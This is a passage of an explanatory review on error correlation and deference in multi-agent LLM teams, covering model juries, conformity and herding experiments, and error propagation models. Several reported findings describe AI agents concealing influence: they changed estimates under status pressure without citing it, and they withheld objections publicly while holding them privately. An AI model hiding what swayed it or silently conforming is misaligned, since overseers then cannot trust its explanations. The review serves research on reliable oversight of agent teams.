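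In the example, followers might copy the lead 85% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. The overall deference rate would still be 80%, but each follower's error rate would drop to 18%, and the chance that at least 15 are wrong would halve to about 10%. The rate at which followers copy the lead's mistakes is therefore a better measure of the danger than the overall deference rate.

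### Errors that followers share without copying

The calculations so far leave out errors that agents share without any contact. On one chemistry question in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models all followed the same convention and calculated the energy of a reaction as 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the reference answer gave it per gram. Four separate calculations offered no protection because the mistake was in the choice of unit.

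The overlap is greatest when agents run on the same model. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 15 fairly small models 529 questions whose answers can only be estimated, and formed teams of up to 30 copies of one model. Before the copies communicated, a team of 30 had an average error only 1.7% lower than a single copy's in the median case. Averaging removed the copies' random variation around their model's typical answer to each question, but most of the error was in the typical answer itself. Raising the randomness of the models' output changed the teams' error by about 1% at most. Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but left the shared error unchanged.

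Yes-or-no judgments show similar overlap. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked each of seven models ten times whether an answer matched a reference. On the part of the test set where half the answers were right and half were wrong, a model's ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

Using different models helps, though less than one might hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their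 errors more alike.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested models that choose the better of two responses. Their main panel was five small open-weight models, each with two prompts. They also tested three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5). The frontier models were right 91–93% of the time but erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online products.

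The table applies each measured correlation to 20 followers that never copy a lead. The tasks differ between rows, so the table can't be used to rank models.

| Agents compared | Correlation between errors | Effective number among 20 followers |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model, numerical estimates (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Three models from different companies, forecasts (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.77 | 1.3 |
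| Different small models, numerical estimates (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.59 | 1.6 |
| Three frontier models, choice between responses (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| Nine models from seven families, sentence pairs (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.4 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt, product labels (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Five open-weight models with two prompts each, choice between responses (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 4.1 |

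In the running example, followers that copied the lead 80% of the time and otherwise judged independently were worth about 1.6 fully independent followers. Followers that never copy can be just as prone to failing together if they run on the same model or similar ones. For comparison, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found, as Kim and colleagues did, that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after correcting for how often accurate models agree because both are right. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most strongly correlated pairs combined models from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap between frontier and small open-weight models, with an average correlation of 0.07.

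A more direct approach is to compare how models write. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured how much two models' texts have in common by compressing them together, since shared patterns make the combined file smaller. Among 38 models, the pairs that differed most on this measure had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the pairs that differed least.

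Nobody has established why the overlap is so large. Models may have learned the same misconceptions from similar texts, but some questions are also misleading, and some answer keys are wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič checked the last possibility by removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers, which changed the shared error by only about 5%.

### What shared errors do to the example

A correlation alone doesn't determine how often all 20 followers fail. Suppose they never copy the lead, each is wrong on 30% of buildings, and the correlation is 0.4. In one case, 14.6% of buildings contain a trap that fools every follower, and on the rest each follower is independently wrong 18% of the time. All 20 are then wrong on about one building in seven. In another case, half of the buildings are hard, with each follower independently wrong 59% of the time, and the rest are easy, with each wrong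 1% of the time. The average error and the correlation are the same, but all 20 are wrong on only about one building in 77,000. An operator worried about total failure should therefore count how often it happens on cases with known answers, as Kohli did, as well as calculating a correlation.

A panel with a higher effective number can also be less accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five open-weight ones, the mixed panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, compared with 1.4 for GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 together. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three-model panel, because the open-weight models were much less accurate.

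Extra agents can still be useful when their errors overlap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write 48 versions of a program from one specification and ran each on a million test inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many of these failures came from hard or ambiguous passages in the specification. Taking the majority output of three versions still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

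When followers share errors and also copy the lead, both effects enter the correlation:

ρ = (d²q(1 − q) + 2d(1 − d)c + (1 − d)²r × p(1 − p)) / (e(1 − e))

Here r is the correlation between two followers' own errors, and c is the covariance between the lead's error and a follower's own. With no copying, the formula reduces to ρ = r. If the errors of every pair of agents in the example, including the lead, have a correlation of 0.4 when the agents judge alone, c is about 0.073. Increasing d from 0 to 0.8 then raises the correlation from 0.40 to 0.75 and lowers the effective number of followers from 2.3 to 1.3. Copying removes less diversity here than in the original example, where the effective number fell from 20 to 1.6, because the followers' errors were already correlated before any copying.

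Shared errors also weaken the followers as a check on the lead. If errors are independent, a follower that judges alone disagrees with a wrong lead 70% of the time. With a correlation of 0.4, this falls to a third, because the follower tends to make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues saw the same effect when they used one model to mark other models' multiple-choice answers. The marking model overestimated the accuracy of less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

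## Measuring how far AI followers defer

The calculations so far used an assumed deference rate, but an operator has to measure it. This requires knowing what each follower would have answered alone, as well as how often followers agree with the lead, because followers that never copy the lead still agree with it on 62% of buildings.

### Helpful and harmful switches

To measure deference, the operator gives each follower cases with known answers and records its verdicts, first without the lead's verdict and then with it. A change from wrong to right is a helpful switch, and a change from right to wrong is a harmful one.

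In the running example, 1,000 buildings fall into four groups:

| Lead's verdict | Follower's verdict alone | Buildings | Effect of copying the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 560 | None |
| Right | Wrong | 240 | Helpful switch |
| Wrong | Right | 140 | Harmful switch |
| Wrong | Wrong | 60 | None |

The helpful rate is the share of the 240 buildings on which the follower switches to the lead's right answer. The harmful rate is the share of the 140 on which it switches to the lead's wrong one. If the follower keeps its verdict whenever the lead agrees with it, then:

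Accuracy after seeing the lead = 0.70 + 0.24 × helpful rate − 0.14 × harmful rate

If both rates are 50%, the follower's accuracy rises from 70% to 75%. If the helpful rate is 30% and the harmful rate is 60%, accuracy falls to 68.8%. Accuracy stays the same when the harmful rate is 0.24 / 0.14, or about 1.7, times the helpful rate.

In general, the break-even ratio is the lead's odds of being right divided by the follower's. Here that is 4 divided by 7/3, or about 1.7. A lead that is right 90% of the time would raise the ratio to 3.9, and one that is right 75% of the time would lower it to 1.3. A follower that is quite easy to mislead can therefore still gain from a much better lead, but not from one that is only slightly better.

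A follower that blindly copies the lead on a fixed share d of cases has helpful and harmful rates that both equal d. If a follower's helpful rate is higher than its harmful rate, it has some ability to recognise the lead's mistakes.

When the lead and the follower make the same errors, there are fewer opportunities for either kind of switch. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, the number of buildings falls from 240 to about 167 for one kind of switch and from 140 to about 67 for the other. The break-even ratio rises to 2.5, but blind copying gains ten percentage points at most.

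The risk of many followers failing together depends only on the harmful rate. When the lead is wrong, a follower is wrong with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × harmful rate. At a harmful rate of 60%, about 14 of the 20 followers are wrong at once, compared with six if they judge alone. This risk can be high even when followers are well below the break-even.

Models sometimes change their answers simply because someone asks again, so the operator should also repeat the question without the lead's verdict and count those changes separately. The test also needs many cases. A hundred buildings offer only about 14 opportunities for a harmful switch, so a measured rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 26 percentage points either way. With 1,000 buildings, the margin is about eight points.

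Finally, the test should resemble the real arrangement. Many experiments leave the agent's first answer in the conversation, but a working follower usually sees the lead's verdict before answering. Experimenters also tend to make up the lead's wrong verdicts, which may be less convincing than mistakes the lead would actually make and defend. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) reports that other agents' rhetoric influences a deciding agent's judgment, and that the effect varies with the agent's ability and the task.

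### Misleading agents and correcting them

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) counted both kinds of switch in four small open-weight models. Each model answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions alone, then answered again after seeing scripted answers from six simulated peers, such as "I go with (B)".

In the comparison condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers and corrected 32.7% of their wrong ones. When all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers, an increase of 47 percentage points. When all six gave the right answer, the models corrected 51.5% of their wrong ones, a smaller increase of 19 points.

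Part of this gap comes from the comparison condition, in which the right answer already had three votes and no wrong answer had more than one. The rates are closer under full agreement, with a ratio of 1.2. Qu and colleagues suggest two further reasons for the gap. The peers gave answers without reasons, and an answer alone may be enough to make a model doubt a right answer but not to help it solve a problem it has failed. The questions a model first got wrong were also probably harder.

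A ratio of 1.2 is below the running example's break-even of 1.7, so agents that are easier to mislead than to correct can still gain from a better lead. However, the models vary widely around this average. The table shows what would happen in the running example if followers responded to the lead as each model responded to six unanimous peers. One lead would probably have less influence than six peers, so the last two columns are only illustrations.

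| Model | Harmful rate | Helpful rate | Ratio | Follower's accuracy after seeing the lead | Followers wrong, of 20, when the lead is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No switching | 0% | 0% | – | 70.0% | 6.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 18.4% | 5.0% | 3.7 | 68.6% | 8.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.3% | 39.9% | 1.5 | 71.0% | 14.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6% | 59.0% | 1.3 | 73.0% | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.5% | 98.2% | 1.0 | 80.2% | 19.4 |

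Gemma was the hardest to mislead, but it hardly ever accepted a correction, so it is the only one of the four models that would lose accuracy. Qwen would gain the most accuracy, so an operator who compared only average accuracy would choose it, even though its followers would be the most likely to fail together. Nearly all of them would fail whenever the lead did.

Some of these switches were not caused by the peers' answers. When all six peers said they were unsure, Mistral and Llama still changed about 44% of their answers, compared with 7% for Qwen and 9% for Gemma. An operator who doesn't test for this could mistake an unstable model for one that defers to its peers.

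Counting only helpful and harmful switches also misses changes from one wrong answer to another. When all the peers agreed on a wrong answer, the models changed 56.8% of their initially wrong answers to that one, compared with 20.7% when the peers were split. These changes don't affect accuracy, but they turn scattered errors into identical ones. They can't happen in the underwriting example, which has only two verdicts, but they could if the followers had to name a price.

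### Whether the lead's status matters

A lead often has a title, and experimental results differ on how much the title adds to the influence of the lead's opinion. When Qu and colleagues gave one of the six divided peers a label such as "team leader", the harmful rate rose from 15.6% to 20.6%, while the helpful rate fell slightly, from 32.7% to 30.4%.

The number of labelled peers also varied from one to five. With five labelled peers instead of one, models switched to those peers' answer about 30 percentage points more often when it was right and 28 points more often when it was wrong. But the unlabelled peers always gave the opposing answer, so adding labels also increased the number of peers giving the labelled answer, from a minority of one to a majority of five. The increase therefore can't show how much of the effect came from the labels.

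The effect was much larger in the treatment-plan experiment by Huang and colleagues. Describing the biased clinician as highly experienced raised the number of runs that ended with the worse plan from zero to all ten. The two agents after the clinician were an auditor, which checked for allergies, dosing errors and treatments the patient must not receive, and a summarizer, which issued the final plan. Both received the correct plan, which an earlier agent had derived from the guidelines. Without the description, they chose that plan even though the clinician had just argued against it.

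Huang and colleagues call the failure deterministic, but ten failures out of ten would also be quite likely at a true rate of 90%, and are compatible with rates down to about 70%. The auditor also had little scope to object, because its instructions limited it to procedural checks and discouraged new clinical reasoning. Because the clinician was always wrong, the experiment could not measure helpful switches. The same words might have been useful with a clinician who was usually right.

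Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, tested current models and varied the status of the person who disagreed with them. An AI agent played an associate at an audit firm and estimated a figure in a client's accounts, such as how much of the money customers owed would never be paid. The agent then received a message, with no new evidence, that someone considered the estimate too high or too low. The critic was the partner in charge of the audit, a fellow associate, a reviewer from another firm or the client's finance chief. As a control, Wang also asked the agents simply to confirm or revise their estimates.

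Wang ran this experiment in 12 settings, each a model with a particular amount of reasoning. In nine settings, the partner's disagreement moved estimates significantly more than the control did, and the fellow associate's disagreement did in seven. The partner had significantly more influence than the associate in six.

The table shows how much further estimates moved than in the control for five of the settings. Each value is a percentage of the gap between the client's figure and the audit team's expected figure.

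| Model | Partner | Fellow associate | Outside reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.4 | −2.8 | −2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.1 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.1 | 9.2 | 12.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 66.9 | 32.4 | 56.5 |

Rank had a clear effect on Claude Sonnet 5.5, which changed its estimate a lot for the partner and hardly at all for a colleague. GPT-6 Astra barely changed its estimate for anyone. Gemma changed its estimate for everyone in the table, and more for an outsider than for a colleague, so rank alone doesn't explain its behaviour. The client's finance chief, who had an interest in the outcome, had much less influence on most models. When the finance chief argued for the client's own figure, the GPT-6 models, Opus and Sonnet didn't lower their estimates in any trial.

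The agents' explanations rarely revealed the influence. Agents that changed their estimates usually derived the new figure from the case file again, and only a minority mentioned the person who had disagreed. An operator who looks for deference in followers' explanations would therefore miss much of it.

Wang's cases have no correct estimate, so we can't tell which movements were helpful and which were harmful. Not moving at all isn't necessarily best, either. A partner's disagreement carries some information if partners are usually right, and a follower that ignores a better lead misses every helpful switch.

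*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) found no consistent effect of authority on whether agents objected in public. The experiment put 20 agents into group discussions of 100 proposals, such as a neighbourhood ban on petrol leaf blowers. Sixteen of the agents had instructions that gave them a private belief against the proposal. Each proposal had one of five levels of authority behind it, from casual mentions by a few people to an order from a chief executive or government. Across eight models, between 80% and 88% of opponents didn't object in public at each level, and the share was highest at the weakest level. A test on all the data found a difference between levels, but separate tests found no significant difference in six of the eight models.

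This result is weaker evidence against an effect of status than it seems. Each proposal appeared at only one level of authority, so comparing levels also means comparing different topics. YS had GPT-5.4 write most of the scenarios and told it to make dissent bring social penalties at every level, which makes the weak levels more like the strong ones. The agents also had the goal of fitting in, and conformity fell by an average of 14 percentage points when YS removed it. Conformity rates were above 80% even for casual remarks, so a stronger authority had little room to raise them.

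Huang and colleagues compared a description of the clinician's experience with no description, while YS compared weaker endorsements with stronger ones and had no scenario without an endorsement. Both results are consistent with agents responding to the presence of an endorsement but not to its strength. YS's agents still objected in private but withheld their objections in public, which is closer to obedience than to deference.

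Other results also conflict. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) separated a source's label from its accuracy and found that models gave more weight to human experts than to other language models. Wang cites one line of research in which a verified source's endorsement reversed most of a model's correct answers, and a study in which presenting the user as an expert made almost no difference.

Wang's own experiment is the best guide to the effect of rank, because the case and the wording stayed the same while the critic changed. It suggests that status matters a lot to some current models and very little to others. An operator can't assume either result, but can test how much status matters by running the same cases with and without the lead's title.

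### How AI agents follow a crowd

When followers can see one another's decisions, small early differences can also grow. The largest experiment on this is in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, by Hashemi, Ji and colleagues. It follows the design of Music Lab, a 2006 study in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs in parallel online markets. Some markets showed how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song.

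Hashemi and colleagues tested 13 models on 48 newly generated songs, which the agents knew only from titles and lyrics. The agents acted one after another. Each agent received an age, a gender, a country and favourite kinds of music. It picked four titles from the list, read the lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend.

Each model ran in 17 separate populations. In one, 1,440 agents chose without any information about the others. In eight populations of 720, agents saw how many recommendations each song had so far, with the titles in random order. In another eight of the same size, the most recommended songs also came first in the list. The total across all models was 168,480 agents.

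The main measure was how far each song's share of recommendations moved from its share in the population without social information. If a song's share is s with that information and s₀ without it, then:

Divergence = sum over all songs of s × log(s / s₀)

The result is zero if the shares are identical. All 13 models diverged significantly. On average, their divergence was about nine times that of the people in Music Lab when agents saw only the counts, and about four times when the list was also sorted by popularity.

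Divergence grows faster than the shift in shares, so these multiples don't mean that nine or four times as many choices changed. If two songs start out equally popular, a shift to a 60–40 split gives a divergence of about 0.02. A divergence nine times as large corresponds to a split of about 79–21. That is a shift of about 29 percentage points rather than 10, or about three times as large.

The agents who went first had a lasting influence. When songs were listed by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later choices better than the songs' independent appeal did, for every model. For Gemma 3 4B, early and later choices had a correlation of 0.998, while the songs' popularity and independent appeal had a correlation of 0.118. For GPT-5, the two figures were much closer, at 0.889 and 0.815. Among people who saw the counts without the popularity ordering, independent appeal was the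 better predictor.

People also tended to correct early mistakes. Hashemi and colleagues split each population's choices into an earlier and a later half and compared how closely each half matched the songs' independent appeal. The later half matched more closely in 15 of the 16 human populations. Among the AI populations, the match improved in some and worsened in others, and the average change was close to zero when songs were listed by popularity. The experiment can't rule out that the AI populations would have corrected their mistakes over a longer sequence.

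An open dissenter didn't reliably correct AI groups either. Midway through each of YS's discussions, one agent voiced serious concerns and asked whether it was the only one. This raised open opposition by more than 30 percentage points in 48% of discussions for GPT-4o, but in at most 26% for each of the other seven models.

More capable models followed the crowd less. In Hashemi and colleagues' experiment, a model's score on a general ability index correlated with its divergence at −0.85 with the ordered list and −0.55 with counts alone. GPT-5 came close to the human level with the ordered list, while Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as people did. In Wang's results, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 also moved less in response to the partner than smaller models from the same companies did. YS found no relation between ability and conformity, but the discussions had no right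 answer for a more capable model to work out. Greater ability didn't guarantee that a group would correct itself.

Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge limits to the comparison with people. People in Music Lab listened to songs and downloaded them, while the agents read lyrics and made recommendations. People could also try as many songs as they liked, whereas each agent had to choose four. When agents could choose 12, divergence fell, although the main patterns remained. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human figures as a rough benchmark and call for a matched experiment with people. The ordered list, however, may exaggerate how much people followed popularity, because they were much more inclined than most models to pick songs near the top of a list whatever its order.

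The experiment is also only indirect evidence about leads. The agents followed a running count built up by hundreds of others, not one agent's assessment, and they exchanged no arguments. A song recommendation has no right answer, so divergence shows influence, not error. All the agents in a population ran on the same model. The results are most relevant to followers that see a tally of earlier verdicts, where the lead is the first to vote.

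For such followers, the number of agents in the tally matters as well as the proportions. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, asked a small model whether it would share a political post after some of its contacts had done so. The probability was at most 1% when two of ten contacts had shared the post, but between 20% and 94%, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. A deference rate measured with five visible followers may therefore not hold for 20, or for a different kind of case.

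### How people weigh others' choices

In cascade experiments, where economists can calculate how much weight others' choices deserve, people tend to give them too little. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined 13 such experiments. To be right as often as possible, players should have abandoned their own evidence once it was more likely to be wrong than right. On average, they did so only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1. When following others was the better choice, players did so less than half the time. An earlier version of the paper reports that players earned 53% of what was possible in those situations, which Weizsäcker describes as only slightly better than choosing at random.

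Researchers disagree about the size of this bias. Weizsäcker estimated the reliability of the players' evidence from the data, although the experimenters had set that reliability and told the players what it was. *Do We Follow Others when We Should?* (Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel, 2012) repeated the analysis with the true values and a slightly different collection of experiments. In this analysis, players began to follow others more often than not once their own evidence was 61% likely to be wrong, compared with 68% in Weizsäcker's. When following was the better choice, players followed 60% of the time, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis. In a later experiment with almost 20,000 decisions, the same researchers found hardly any bias.

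In the running example, the lead is right 63% of the time when its verdict conflicts with a follower's evidence, which is odds of about 1.7 to 1. (The break-even ratio is the same number because it compares the same two groups of buildings.) These odds fall between the two estimates, so the average person would keep their own verdict by Weizsäcker's estimate but just about follow the lead by Ziegelmeyer and colleagues' estimate. The lead would have to be right about 82% of the time overall for the odds to reach 2 to 1.

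The AI experiments don't allow the same comparison. Qu and colleagues, for example, didn't tell their models how reliable the peers were, so the harmful rate of 62.9% doesn't by itself show that the models trusted their peers too much. An operator who knows how accurate the lead and the followers are can give the followers those figures and check how often they copy the lead when its answer conflicts with their own.

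If followers copied the lead in only half of these conflicts, roughly as people might, each would be right 75% of the time, compared with 80% if they always copied. But when the lead was wrong, about 13 of the 20 followers would also be wrong, instead of all 20.

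## Tracing a lead's error through a team of agents at work

In most of the deference experiments, an agent saw other opinions and gave one answer. Agents at work exchange messages over many steps, so a lead's mistake can reach an agent that never read the lead's message. The mistake's effect may not show until much later.

### Following one mistake

Suppose the lead misreads a flood map and writes that a warehouse lies outside the flood zone. Ten steps later, the team reports that the price is adequate. To trace that conclusion back to the misread map, an operator has to follow the flood-zone claim through the steps in between. Tracking only the conclusion isn't enough, because it could be wrong for other reasons.

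Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, designed a record for tracing such errors. The record lists where the error entered, what spread it, what evidence contradicted it, who noticed, what they did and where the wrong result appeared. In the warehouse case, the error enters with the misread map. A shared summary might spread it, and an old claim for water damage might contradict it.

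The operator also has to decide which agents have adopted the claim. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, count an agent as adopting a claim if its output implies the claim or its conclusion would fail without it. A follower that writes "price adequate, no flood surcharge needed" has adopted the lead's claim without repeating it, so a search for "flood zone" would miss that agent.

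The opposite mistake is to count every repetition of an error as adoption. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, withdrew an earlier finding for this reason. In the experiments, teams of three agents planned a trip, and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination. Rodrigues had reported that showing agents their teammates' full outputs raised the rate of false statements from 49% to 66%, and had called this contamination. But the model that scored the outputs may have counted sentences that pointed out the error, such as "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona".

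The original outputs no longer existed, so Rodrigues re-scored a later set, in which the rate had risen from 29% to 55%. Three judge models separated wrong values that an agent asserted from those it attributed to someone else. By this count, sharing outputs had no detectable effect on how often agents asserted wrong values. Of 50 outputs by the booking agent's teammates, 49 attributed the wrong destination to another source and none asserted it. This doesn't show that sharing outputs is safe in general, because the prompts asked agents to point out discrepancies, no human has checked the judges' labels, and 2 of 40 outputs from teams running on a different model did assert the wrong destination.

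An operator should also check whether any agent produced the final answer. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs of one system and found that a content filter had stopped the coordinator in 26 of them. In 25 of these, the surrounding program then printed an answer that no agent had given. For 21 of those 25 runs, the published labels list an agent other than the coordinator as the cause of the failure.

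### Announcing a claim or passing it along

A lead agent can announce a wrong claim to 20 followers at once, or the claim can pass from one follower to the next. Suppose that each follower that receives the claim has a 90% chance of adopting it, independently of the others, and that any follower that rejects it passes on the correct claim.

When the lead announces an error to all 20 followers, an average of 18 adopt it, and a follower that rejects it has no effect on the others. In a chain, the first follower to reject the error keeps it from everyone after, so the average falls to 7.9. The last follower in the chain, which gives the team's answer, adopts the error only 12% of the time. The chance that all 20 adopt it is the same in both arrangements, 0.9^20 or about 12%, because every follower has to accept it.

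When the lead announces a claim to all its followers, an operator can check it before it goes out, each follower can reject it, and whoever collects the answers can notice that they conflict. If followers can reply, one good objection may also persuade the lead to withdraw the claim for everyone. When the claim passes along a chain, an error can be corrected at any handoff, and earlier corrections protect more agents.

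Real chains often lose part of this advantage. In the two chain systems that Xie and colleagues tested, later agents could read earlier outputs as well as the latest one. An agent that comes after a correction may therefore see both the error and the correction, and have to choose between them.

Chains can also turn right claims into wrong ones, one of three outcomes that Ganguly and colleagues distinguish at each handoff. If each follower overturns 2% of the right claims it receives, a 20-follower chain whose lead is wrong on 20% of buildings ends up wrong on about 17%. At 2.5%, the new errors cancel out the corrections, and at higher rates the chain does worse than its lead. Ganguly and colleagues predicted which chains would end in a wrong answer slightly better when they estimated the risk of error across several handoffs instead of only at the last one. The improvement was 0.03 on a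 scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### How a false claim becomes the consensus

Xie and colleagues model how a claim spreads when agents exchange messages over several rounds. For each agent i, s_i is the probability that it has adopted the false claim. In the next round, this becomes:

new s_i = (1 − δ) × s_i + (1 − s_i) × (1 − product over all senders j of (1 − β × s_j))

The first part covers an agent that has already adopted the claim. It gives the claim up with probability δ, which combines self-correction, outside checks and forgetting. The second part covers an agent that hasn't adopted the claim. Each sender that has adopted it passes it on with probability β, which is different from the β used earlier for ties. The chance that at least one sender succeeds is 1 minus the product of each sender's chance of failing.

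Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 for a team of five agents that all heard one another. In the model, this means an agent adopts the claim 37% of the time after hearing it from one teammate and 84% of the time after hearing it from four. The model treats the four messages as separate attempts to persuade, even if all four senders are repeating the lead.

A claim's coverage is the average of s_i over all agents. Xie and colleagues define a false consensus as coverage that stays above a chosen threshold for a set number of rounds. Whether it lasts depends on δ, the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round, which they estimated at between 0 and 0.025 across teams. Even at 0.025, an agent would keep a claim it had adopted for an average of 40 rounds.

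These estimates come from an artificial test, however. Xie and colleagues gave one agent a random codeword and counted the others as adopting it if they repeated it. The codeword had no meaning, so agents had no reason to reject it. The estimates therefore measure how readily agents repeat text, which may differ from how readily they believe a false claim.

The model also gives a condition for a small error to grow:

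β × ρ(A) > δ

Here A is the table of who receives messages from whom, and ρ(A) is its spectral radius (not a correlation), which measures how strongly messages feed back through the team. The spectral radius is 4 for five agents that all exchange messages with one another, and √20, or about 4.5, for a team whose lead exchanges messages with 20 followers.

If messages travel only one way, from a lead to its followers or down a chain, ρ(A) is 0 and the condition cannot hold, but an error can still reach every agent in a single pass. In the one-way chain that Xie and colleagues tested, the codeword reached 92% of agents on average. Failing to meet the condition therefore doesn't mean a lead's announcement is safe, though the condition can indicate whether repeated discussion will make an error grow. Xie and colleagues call it a heuristic and warn against using it as a calibrated prediction of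 risk.

The researchers also tested a meaningful claim, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They put it in the first agent's instructions and ran teams of three or four agents on six software frameworks. In five frameworks, every agent adopted the claim in every run. In the sixth, an average of 89% of agents adopted it. Some teams included a reviewer, but the reviewer didn't reliably stop the claim from spreading.

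In the two frameworks with a central agent, errors that began with that agent reached 100% coverage, while those that began with a worker reached only 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other. The central agent's claims go straight to the workers, but a worker's claim has to get past the central agent before other workers see it.

A single β for every link can't easily explain this gap. With the values Xie and colleagues estimated for a central agent and its workers (β = 0.67, δ = 0), the model predicts that a worker's error would also spread to nearly everyone within a few rounds. The results suggest that central agents accepted workers' claims much less readily than workers accepted theirs. An operator who uses the model should therefore measure β separately in each direction.

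Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to reverse the longer agents build on them. When the researchers corrected the error at step 2, the team had produced 1.0 rounds of material based on it. This rose to 2.9 rounds at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. A later correction therefore has more to undo. But the measure counts only material produced before the correction, so it would rise even if every late correction worked.

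### Adding up the routes an error can take

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, predict how strongly an error will affect a team's final output from measurements of each agent. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the same case twice, once normally and once with an added error.
2. Have a separate model score how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs. It gives scores from 0 to 1 for four kinds of error: factual errors, hallucinations, departures from the source and irrelevance.
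3. For each agent, estimate how changes in earlier messages alter what it reads, and how changes in what it reads alter what it writes.
4. Multiply these effects along each route from the error to the final output, and add up the routes.

Suppose three followers read a lead's report and a summarizer combines their answers. With only one kind of error, each effect is a single number. Say 90% of a change in the report appears in each follower's input, and a follower's output changes 80% as much as its input. Each follower's output then changes by 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 times the original amount. If 30% of each follower's change appears in the summarizer's input, and the summarizer's output also changes 80% as much as its input, then:

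Effect of an error in the lead's report = 3 × 0.72 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.52

Effect of an error in one follower's output = 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24

Although the lead's error passes through more agents, it has about twice the effect because it arrives by three routes. Unlike the growth condition of Xie and colleagues, this calculation works for one-way teams. It can also give each agent its own tendency to accept or weaken an error.

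Yu and colleagues tested the method on three Qwen models in six team arrangements, using questions that require facts from several documents. The method's predictions had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.85 with the measured effects, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for the best method that ignored the steps in between. But its average error in predicting the size of the effects was 0.22 to 0.24, barely better than the other method's 0.25 to 0.26. It is therefore more useful for comparing team designs than for predicting how large the effects will be. It also predicts changes in content, which don't always make the final answer wrong.

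The same experiments measured how much accuracy depends on where an error enters. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when every agent that read the shared input received the false information, but by only about 2 to 4 points when one agent received it. An error in shared input differs somewhat from a lead's error, because followers may have their own evidence against what a lead tells them, so the larger figures are most relevant to a lead whose summary replaces the original file.

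How the team was organized also mattered. With one model, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a team of densely connected agents, but only from 34% to 28% in a team that worked through rounds of feedback. The largest model was the most accurate before Yu and colleagues added errors, but it lost 21 to 33 points when the false information was shared.

Measuring each agent's work can also help find where a fault began. The agent whose work deteriorates most may only be passing on another agent's mistake. Yu and colleagues therefore subtract the part of each agent's decline that is explained by earlier agents' declines, then choose the agent with the largest remainder. When they disabled one agent as a test, this method identified it 77% of the time, compared with 43% for choosing the agent with the largest decline. However, the disabled agent wrote only that no answer was available, and a plausible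 mistake would probably be harder to find.

### Why failed teams didn't use the evidence they had

Wang and colleagues applied their record to 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Of these, 88 came from a collection in which people had marked the decisive mistake. In those 88 runs, the error typically entered 18% of the way through. The median distance from its origin to the visible failure was 5.5 steps, or about two thirds of the run, and the longest was 126 steps. In 37 of the 88 runs, the error originated before the marked step, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption.

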